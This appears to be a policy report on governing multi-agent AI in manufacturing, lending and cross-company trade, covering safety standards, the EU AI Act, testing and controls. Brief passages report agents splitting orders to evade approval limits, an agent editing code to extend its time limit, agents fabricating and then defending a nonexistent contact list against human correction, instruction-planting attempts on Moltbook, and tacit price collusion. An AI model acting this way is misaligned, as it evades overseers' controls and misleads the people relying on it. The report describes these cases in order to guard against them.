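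*Agent Manufacturing* (2026), a position paper, describes a different risk, in which each agent makes a sensible choice but the choices together make production unstable. For example, one agent might slow a machine to save energy while another orders extra work to make up the lost output. The published experiments do not show how often this happens. They are too few and too different to give an error rate for agent teams in factories, and none includes a count of failures from a factory in normal operation.

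### Rules that keep protective functions separate

Machine-safety standards limit the physical harm a bad agent could cause. ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 cover the parts of a machine's controls that protect people, such as a light curtain that stops a press when somebody reaches inside. IEC 61508 sets general rules for safety-related electronics and software, and ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. EU AI law also has its own rules for machinery.

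A factory can let agents schedule work or send commands to a machine's ordinary controls while a separate safety controller monitors the light curtain, guards and emergency stop. If a worker opens a guard, the safety controller cuts the power even if every agent commands the machine to keep moving. This separation also avoids having to certify the agents, because IEC 61508 requires software that shares a system with a safety function to meet the safety requirements too, unless the developer can show that the two are sufficiently independent.

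Certifying multi-agent LLM systems would be difficult for the same reasons as in aviation. ISO 13849-1 has five levels of reliability, and the second-highest requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, although developers could spread those hours over many machines.

Before workers repair a machine, the US lockout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, requires the employer to isolate it from its energy source, usually with a physical lock. A stop command or an off button does not count as isolation. If an agent wrongly concluded that the repair was over and ordered a restart, the machine would have no power.

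These protections do not cover most of the failures in the factory experiments. A safety controller would stop a robot from hitting a worker, but would let it put the wrong block on a plate. It also would not detect a late order, or a drying temperature that was safe for the operator but too high for the drug. The program that removed impossible actions in Köhle and colleagues' simulation is not a substitute for a safety controller, because it was built to help the agents finish their tasks and nobody tested whether it would protect people.

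## The EU AI Act in the three sectors

The EU's AI Act covers banks, factories and airlines. It lists credit scoring as a high-risk use and regulates it directly, but for machinery and aircraft it leaves most of the detail to existing laws on those products. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so banks do not yet have to follow the Act's rules on logging or human oversight for their loan agents.

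The Act applies to firms that supply or use AI systems in the EU, and to firms elsewhere if someone uses the system's output in the EU. It would not cover a London lender with only British customers.

### Routes and dates

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Its supplier may intend it for a use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. Or it may be a safety component of a product, or a product in its own right, that needs an outside safety assessment under a law listed in Annex I.

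| Use | Route | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, and life and health insurance | Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components in machinery | Machinery law, which the Commission must amend | 2 August 2027 | By 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components in aviation | Aviation law | No fixed date | No fixed date |
| Chatbots in any sector | Transparency rules | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

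The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set the new dates. It came into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), six days before the duties for credit scoring would have begun.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A firm that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. A bank therefore has no official standard for what its agents should log.

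Systems already in use on the new dates are also exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. A bank that starts using its loan agents in November 2027 could avoid the duties until it makes such a change. A team of agents might lose this exemption quickly because it changes often, although the law does not specify whether replacing one of four agents is a significant change.

### Which agents the Act covers

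In finance, Annex III covers systems that judge whether a person is likely to repay, and systems that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude systems that score only companies, that only set the price of a loan, or whose main purpose is to detect fraud. They also exclude loans for leisure and travel, which the Commission does not consider essential. Annex III does not cover home insurance, so a European version of Allianz's system for spoiled food would probably not be high-risk.

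How the Act applies to a product depends largely on which section of Annex I lists the law covering that product. The high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, but only a few of the Act's articles apply to those in Section B. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the part of the draft guidelines on products is out of date on machinery.

The Commission now has to write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on logging, log retention, human oversight and incident reporting. The amendment lists the articles to carry over but omits Article 26, which contains the duties of firms that use a high-risk system. Unless the Commission goes further, the rules may require the builder of a machine, but not the factory that runs it, to keep the machine's logs.

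Most production agents would not be safety components. The amended Act excludes from this category systems used only for purposes such as efficiency, automation or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The agents that moved wooden blocks in Köhle and colleagues' simulated factory would probably be excluded. According to the European Commission's draft, a camera system that stops a robot when somebody enters its cell would be a safety component, and so would a system that supervises another system's safety function. An agent that only monitors the camera system could therefore be one too.

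Aviation law is also in Section B. When the Commission writes aviation rules on AI safety components, it has to take the AI Act's requirements into account, and the amendment extends this duty to seven more articles of aviation law. The duty is worded more weakly than the instruction for machinery and has no deadline. For agents that control aircraft or air traffic, the certification rules and EASA's proposals will therefore matter more than the Act. An airline's customer-service chatbot is not usually high-risk, but since August the airline has had to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI.

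In all three sectors, Annex III also classes systems as high-risk if they allocate work based on staff members' behaviour or personal traits, or evaluate their performance. An agent that schedules machines may be exempt, but it could become high-risk if it also gives the best shifts to the fastest workers. Annex I does not list medicines, so drug makers must look mainly to the rules for their own industry, including the draft Annex 22.

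### The duties when agents share a task

The Act divides most duties between two roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A firm that builds a system for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Builds the system so that it records events automatically | Monitors the system in use |
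| Keeping logs | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assigns trained people who have the authority to do so |
| Input data | Explains what data the system needs | Makes sure that the data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Serious incidents | Reports them to the authorities, usually within 15 days | Immediately tells the provider, then the authorities |

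The logs must record events that help to identify risks and substantial changes, and to monitor the system. The Act lists the minimum contents of a log for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, but not for credit scoring, and it does not mention messages between agents. A regulator could object that a log containing only the verification agent's "pass" does not make the system traceable enough for its purpose, but the bank would have no official list to check the log against beforehand.

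Six months is also a short time to keep logs about a loan, because a borrower may not default until the second year. Banks have to keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law requires, which may mean keeping them longer.

The duty on input data most closely fits the loan with the December bonus, since one payslip with a bonus is not representative of a year's income. The Act also requires providers to make high-risk systems as resilient as possible to errors within the system, including errors from its interaction with other systems. This requirement could cover error propagation, but the Act does not set a test for it.

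Human oversight is harder to apply to a team of agents. The Act requires the people responsible to be able to spot anomalies and to be aware of the tendency to over-trust a machine's output. It does not specify how many of the handoffs between agents a credit officer must be able to see, or whether the review agent's summary is enough.

An unaffordable loan would probably not be a serious incident under the Act, which limits the term to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the agents repeatedly misread foreign payslips and the bank turned away migrants as a result, the bank might have to report unlawful discrimination. The provider has to report once it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood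 of one. It does not first have to identify the agent at fault, which attribution methods often get wrong.

The amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains the article on incident reports. But that article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until the later dates.

### A bank with two suppliers

Suppose a bank in Dublin licenses a language model from one company and an orchestrator from another. It builds intake, verification, pricing and review agents on the model, and uses the system to score loan applicants.

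| Company | Likely role |
|---|---|
| Bank | Provider and deployer of the loan system |
| Model company | Provider of a general-purpose model, and supplier to the bank |
| Orchestrator company | Supplier to the bank, and possibly the provider of a high-risk system |

The bank is a provider from the first day because it developed the combined system and put it into service for its own use. The model company has had separate duties since August 2025, including giving technical information to firms that build on its model.

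The orchestrator company's role depends partly on its marketing. Under the European Commission's draft, high-risk uses would count as part of the product's intended purpose if the company presents it as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them only in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's advertisements showed the product approving loans.

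A bank that buys a complete scoring system starts out as only a deployer. It can become the provider in three ways:

1. It puts its own name on the system.
2. It makes a substantial modification. Replacing the vendor's verification agent could count if the vendor had not planned for this in its assessment and the change affects compliance.
3. It gives a system that was not high-risk a high-risk purpose, for example by telling a general document assistant to judge applicants.

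The original provider must then help the bank. Under the 2026 amendment, this includes supplying technical documentation, giving access for testing, and telling the bank about "known limitations and failure modes". The original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A bank should therefore check for this restriction before it starts building.

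The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with each component supplier that sets out the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. Under the amendment, breaching these duties can also lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for smaller firms.

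Now suppose an applicant's December payslip shows €5,200. The intake agent writes "income €5,200, including a €2,000 December bonus". The orchestrator shortens this to "income €5,200" before passing it on, the other agents rely on that figure, and the bank makes an unaffordable loan. The following logs would help to find the error:

| Log | Who holds it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent's output | Bank | The income with the bonus identified |
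| Orchestrator's instructions and messages | Orchestrator company | How and when the words about the bonus disappeared |
| Verification and pricing agents' inputs | Bank | The income without any mention of the bonus |
| Requests to the model and its replies | Model company, and the bank if it saves them | Whether the model dropped the words while summarising |
| Versions of each component | All three companies | Whether somebody had recently changed the orchestrator |
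| Approval | Bank | Who approved the loan and what they saw |

The bank could compare the intake agent's output with the pricing agent's input to establish that the information disappeared between them. It holds both records, so it could do this even if the orchestrator company had deleted its own. If the bank had saved only each agent's output, it would have "income verified" from one agent and an interest rate from another, and the error would be much harder to locate.

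Only the orchestrator's own log might show whether the cause was a length limit, a bad instruction or a poor summary. If the orchestrator company or the model company is only a supplier, the Act's duty to keep logs does not apply to it, so the bank needs to include log retention in the written agreement with each.

A regulator may not examine these arrangements until something goes wrong, because providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance without an outside inspector. National financial supervisors would normally enforce the Act against the bank, so the bank would answer to them for the missing words even though another company's software removed them.

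### Whether existing definitions are enough

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The definition does not limit a system to one model or one agent. The European Commission acknowledges in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an official answer for businesses, that the law has no separate category for agents, but it considers the existing definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents".

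Under the draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat several AI systems as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person, including when they are agents that act through linked steps. The intake agent turns a payslip into a form, which is a narrow procedural task that the Act can exempt when a system does nothing else. As part of the loan process, the agent would lose that exemption. The bank also could not avoid the high-risk category by having a person approve each loan, because human involvement does not change what the system is for.

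The law firm Gowling WLG also concludes that companies must assess multi-agent systems end to end. This is a good way to catch risks that could be hidden by rating each agent separately under the OCC's framework or EASA's proposal. It also stops a company from splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. But the Commission makes this point only about the uses listed in Annex III. Its draft chapter on products has no equivalent, so it is less clear how to treat a factory safety agent that relies on messages from a scheduling agent.

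The case that the law leaves gaps is stronger when the group of agents keeps changing. A provider has to assess a high-risk system before using it, and again after a substantial modification. If an orchestrator can call on any of ten agents, there are 1,023 possible teams, before counting the orders in which they could work, and the bank cannot test them all. It could describe the permitted agents and limits in its first assessment, since a change the provider planned for is not normally a substantial modification. But that would not cover an agent the orchestrator finds for itself, and a very broad description could make the assessment meaningless.

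The Act also assumes that a person or firm decides what a system is for. Suppose the bank has a general office assistant that it never intended for lending. The orchestrator cannot reach the verification agent, so it queries the assistant about whether an applicant seems reliable. The bank has now used the assistant to help assess creditworthiness, although nobody there changed its purpose. A regulator could reasonably hold the bank responsible because it gave the orchestrator access to the assistant. The bank would still have had no clear point at which to do a new assessment.

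An agent that looks for forged payslips is exempt from the credit-scoring category if its main purpose is fraud detection, even if its output later feeds into a credit score. But the draft guidelines also treat linked systems as one when their combined output influences the decision. They do not fully explain which principle takes priority when the fraud agent is one of five agents in the loan process. The cautious choice is to log the fraud agent's messages like the others', since a false fraud warning could decide the outcome.

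Nair, writing for the news site Forkast, argues that three Commission documents on transparency also fail to address how agents operate. The European Commission (2026) did mention AI agents when it announced its transparency guidelines, so Nair's complaint is about missing detail. The complaint also concerns what people learn about the AI they deal with. Telling an applicant that an email came from AI would not help the bank find an error that arose between two agents.

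The amended Act mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that describe what kinds of system an inspection body is qualified to assess. It places agents among "other emerging AI technologies" and does not define them. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary and has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

Existing definitions therefore seem wide enough to bring the loan agents under the Act, but they do not specify what the bank must log at each handoff or when a change to the team of agents requires a new assessment. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned Commission guidelines that may help, on substantial modifications and on responsibilities along the supply chain. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final classification guidelines by the end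 of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Until then, the Dublin bank could keep a dated list of every agent the orchestrator may call, with each agent's version, permissions and owner, and have software block calls to any other agent. The office assistant could then join the loan process only after somebody added it to the list, so the bank would know when to decide whether it needs a new assessment.

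## Agents that work across company boundaries

The Dublin bank runs its own loan system, so it can block any agent that is not on its list. A manufacturer whose purchasing agent deals with a supplier's sales agent can't block the supplier's agent this way, and usually can't see its instructions or logs.

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has written two government-funded reports on multi-agent systems. In the first, Reid and colleagues (2025) assume that one organisation controls every agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which largely the same team published in August 2026, extends the analysis to agents that belong to different organisations. Both reports mainly review other people's research, so the reliability of their advice depends on the quality of that research.

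### Why safe agents can form an unsafe system

Reid and colleagues argue that interactions between agents make some known failures more common and create new ones, partly because each agent's behaviour depends on the messages it has received. They focus on six kinds of failure and give a hypothetical example of each.

| Failure mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Later agents build on one agent's error | A misread chart leads to orders for ten times too much material |
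| Communication failures | Agents attach different meanings to a message | A grid agent calls a fragile substation "stable", and another agent tells residents that power is back to normal |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models have the same blind spot | Five fraud-detection agents all miss one new scheme |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce an early opinion | A panel of agents adopts the first speaker's social media plan and drops better options |
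| Deficient theory of mind | An agent fails to anticipate what others know or will do | One agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises prices by 250% |
| Mixed motives | Agents meet their own targets at the firm's expense | An agent splits purchases into orders of $9,999 to avoid an approval needed above $10,000 |

In the substation example, neither agent disobeys an instruction. An engineer would accept the grid agent's use of "stable", and most residents would understand the word as the communications agent did. Both agents could easily pass if tested separately.

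Testing single agents is still worthwhile. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of a planner, an executor and a critic in which a flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure. Later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors, so a more reliable planner would have prevented many of the team's failures.

The newer report also describes an unplanned failure in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Using models from more than one developer did not prevent the error from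 spreading.

### Testing in four stages

Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole team in stages, so that the firm finds as many failures as possible while they can do little damage:

1. In simulations, the agents face simplified problems that require them to coordinate.
2. In a sandbox, they work under realistic conditions but cannot affect real systems.
3. In a pilot, they do a limited amount of real work under extra human supervision.
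4. In full use, the firm monitors them for known failures and looks for new ones.

For the factory team that misread 10.5K units as 105K, testers would first show the forecasting agent charts in many styles and numbers in formats such as "105,000" and "105.000,00". They would then plant the wrong forecast in a sandbox and add up the cost of the materials, overtime and transport that the other agents ordered. Finally, they would measure how long a supply chain manager took to trace the plans back to the error.

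Agents may fail more often in real use than in simulation, so Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate observed in simulation by a safety factor. The factor should be larger if the firm is less confident that the simulation matches reality. For example, if the agents order the wrong quantity in 2 of 200 simulated runs, or 1%, a firm using a factor of 5 would plan for a 5% failure rate.

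The size of the factor is a judgement, and the method gives no useful estimate if no run fails, because five times zero is zero. In that case the firm could start from the highest failure rate consistent with 200 runs without a failure, about 1.5% at 95% confidence, and plan for 7.5%. Reid and colleagues also recommend creating difficult conditions, since ordinary runs may never produce a rare failure.

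A successful pilot can be misleading too. The extra supervisors may correct coordination problems that return once the firm reduces supervision.

### Three levels of governance

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* sorts deployments by the minimum set of rules that applies to all the agents. At every level, agents can miscoordinate and errors can spread.

| Level | Who sets the rules | Failures added |
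|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls every agent | None beyond miscoordination and the spread of errors |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept common terms, such as a contract or a marketplace's rules | Dishonest bargaining, overuse of shared resources, collusion, and market swings when many agents react alike |
| Open environments | Nobody sets rules for all the agents | Fake identities, attacks through public tools, and agents that gain lasting influence over shared systems |

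Under federated governance, a failure can benefit the firm whose agent causes it. If two sellers' agents learn that price cuts always bring a matching cut, both may keep prices high without exchanging a message. The newer report cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36% after stations with only one or two competitors adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms did not use language models, but language-model agents have also settled on high prices in simulations. The sellers have little reason to look for the problem, so the marketplace has to monitor prices across all of them.

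Open environments make it hard to know how many parties are involved. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners. A separate assessment found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents in posts, but it doesn't show how often the agents followed them.

A firm can move to a different level without changing its own system. A customer-service agent built for people may start receiving messages from customers' agents, which the firm does not control and has not tested. Staged testing also becomes harder, because a manufacturer cannot put its supplier's agent in a sandbox without the supplier's help. The manufacturer can build an imitation, but the test depends on its guesses about how the supplier's agent works.

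Conversations with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups suggested that in mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately connecting their agents. Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers' negotiators are still people.

### An order that passes through three firms

Suppose a manufacturer needs 10,500 bearings. Its supplier sells them in boxes of ten at £4 a box, so the correct order is 1,050 boxes for £4,200. The manufacturer's purchasing agent sends an order for "quantity: 10,500". The supplier's sales agent counts in boxes, so it offers 10,500 boxes for £42,000. Its reply states only the quantity and the total price. The purchasing agent is allowed to spend up to £50,000 per order, so it accepts.

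The bank's payment agent then compares the order with the supplier's invoice. Both show a quantity of 10,500 and a total of £42,000, so the agent pays a 20% deposit of £8,400. The supplier prepares to ship 105,000 bearings.

| Point in the order | What could stop the error | Who would set it up |
|---|---|---|
| Order | A required entry for the unit, so that the message reads "10,500 bearings" | Both firms |
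| Offer | Software compares the total number of bearings with the production plan | Manufacturer, with the box size from the supplier |
| Acceptance | A person approves any order far larger than usual | Manufacturer |
| Deposit | The bank holds a payment that is unusually large for this supplier | Bank, on the manufacturer's instructions |
| Dispatch | A waiting period gives either firm time to cancel | Both firms |

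Comparing the offer with the production plan is the most direct check, because the plan shows how many bearings the factory needs. Asking both agents to confirm the quantity would not help if each repeated "10,500". A spending limit of £5,000 would have stopped this order, but it would also send many correct orders to a person for review.

The bank can't easily catch the mistake because it never sees the production plan, and £8,400 may look ordinary among the manufacturer's other payments.

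When 105,000 bearings arrive, each firm can examine only part of the history:

| Firm | Records it holds | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Production plan, purchasing agent's instructions and limits, messages sent and received | How the sales agent interpreted the quantity |
| Supplier | Catalogue with the box size, sales agent's trace, dispatch records | How many bearings the factory needed |
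| Bank | Payment instruction, agent's credentials, order and invoice | What either firm meant by "quantity" |

The number 10,500 is the same in all three sets of records, so a search for the step where it changed would find nothing. The error shows up only when someone compares the production plan with the supplier's catalogue. It's also debatable which agent was at fault, since one left out the unit and the other assumed it.

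The manufacturer can reject the offer without the supplier's agreement until its purchasing agent accepts. After that, it can cancel only if the supplier agrees or the contract allows it, and switching off the agent would not undo the order. The bank can stop the deposit before sending it, but afterwards the manufacturer will usually have to ask the supplier to return it. Once the lorry leaves, the supplier can call it back or accept a return, and the firms may argue over who pays for transport.

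*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives a related example in which a buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the buyer realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A second check just before the agent committed the money would have prevented this.

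### Which controls have test evidence

The evidence that agents fail together is stronger than the evidence for most of the proposed remedies.

| Control | Use in the bearings order | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on authority | Software refuses orders above a set amount | Tests in a simulated company |
| Verified identity | The supplier can check which firm the purchasing agent acts for | Tests of a related control in a simulated company, but none between firms |
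| Shared records | Each firm signs its part of a common log | Expert judgement |
| Stopping and reversing actions | A waiting period lets either firm cancel | Expert judgement and experience with other systems |
| A named owner | The head of purchasing answers for the agent's limits | Expert judgement and ordinary management practice |

The best support for limiting agents' authority comes from the spending cap in Microsoft's simulated company. US banks also limit their agents' access, but that is not a test of whether such limits work. The agent must also be unable to change the limit. Reid and colleagues cite The AI Scientist, an experimental research agent that sometimes tried to extend its time limit by editing the code.

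Microsoft's simulation also gives some support for passing on a requester's identity and permissions, though only within one company. Between companies, the supplier also needs a credential issuer it trusts. The technical standards exist, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* found no widely trusted issuer for agents on the open internet.

A payment network can issue credentials within its own system. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent is making a purchase. The launch shows that such a scheme can operate, but not how many bad payments it prevents. Verifying the agents' identities would not have corrected the order for bearings, because both agents were genuine.

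Shared records would help the firms investigate. A common order number would link their logs, and digital signatures would reveal later changes to them. But a signature shows only that a firm vouches for its record, so the supplier could sign an accurate copy of "quantity: 10,500" without revealing that it meant 10,500 boxes.

One argument for being able to stop and reverse agents' actions is that stock exchanges pause trading after sharp price falls. A waiting period leaves time to reverse an order, but a factory that needs bearings tomorrow may not be able to wait a day for the order to become final. In open environments, no single operator can stop agents on every platform, and an operator that tried might be liable for the interruption.

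The newer report also ranks fixed message formats among the most valuable controls. The test evidence is mixed, because extra approval fields did not reduce false emails in Microsoft's discount workflow. A format helps with the bearings only if it includes the unit and both firms define it the same way.

### Singapore's division of responsibility

Naming an owner matters more for settling in advance who has to act when an error occurs than for preventing errors. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), first published on 22 January by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), starts from the principle that people remain accountable for what agents do. The digital ministry's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes the framework as guidance for organisations. It is separate from the guidelines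 that Singapore's financial regulator has proposed for banks and other financial firms.

IMDA gives two reasons why agents complicate accountability. Firms traditionally assign responsibility for fixed workflows, but an agent may choose its own steps. Several parties may also build, supply and run the agent, so each can assume that another is responsible. IMDA therefore advises firms to define responsibilities among their own staff and with outside vendors.

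IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously watch every agent in a large operation. It recommends requiring human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action, and regularly auditing whether approvers still catch mistakes. Users also have responsibilities, so the firm should tell them what the agent can do, what data it can see and what they must check themselves.

The manufacturer could apply this advice by making the head of purchasing responsible for the agent's spending limit and a named buyer responsible for approving unusual orders. If it bought the agent from a vendor, the contract could require the vendor to keep logs and fix faults. On 20 May, IMDA added best practices and case studies on subjects including multi-agent systems and third-party agents, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

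The manufacturer and the supplier need their own agreement on units, cancellation and the cost of returns. A contract with the vendor would not settle who pays for the unwanted bearings, because the supplier is not a party to it. The two firms could agree, for example, that a firm whose agent sends a quantity without a unit pays to return the goods, which would avoid a dispute over which agent caused the mistake.
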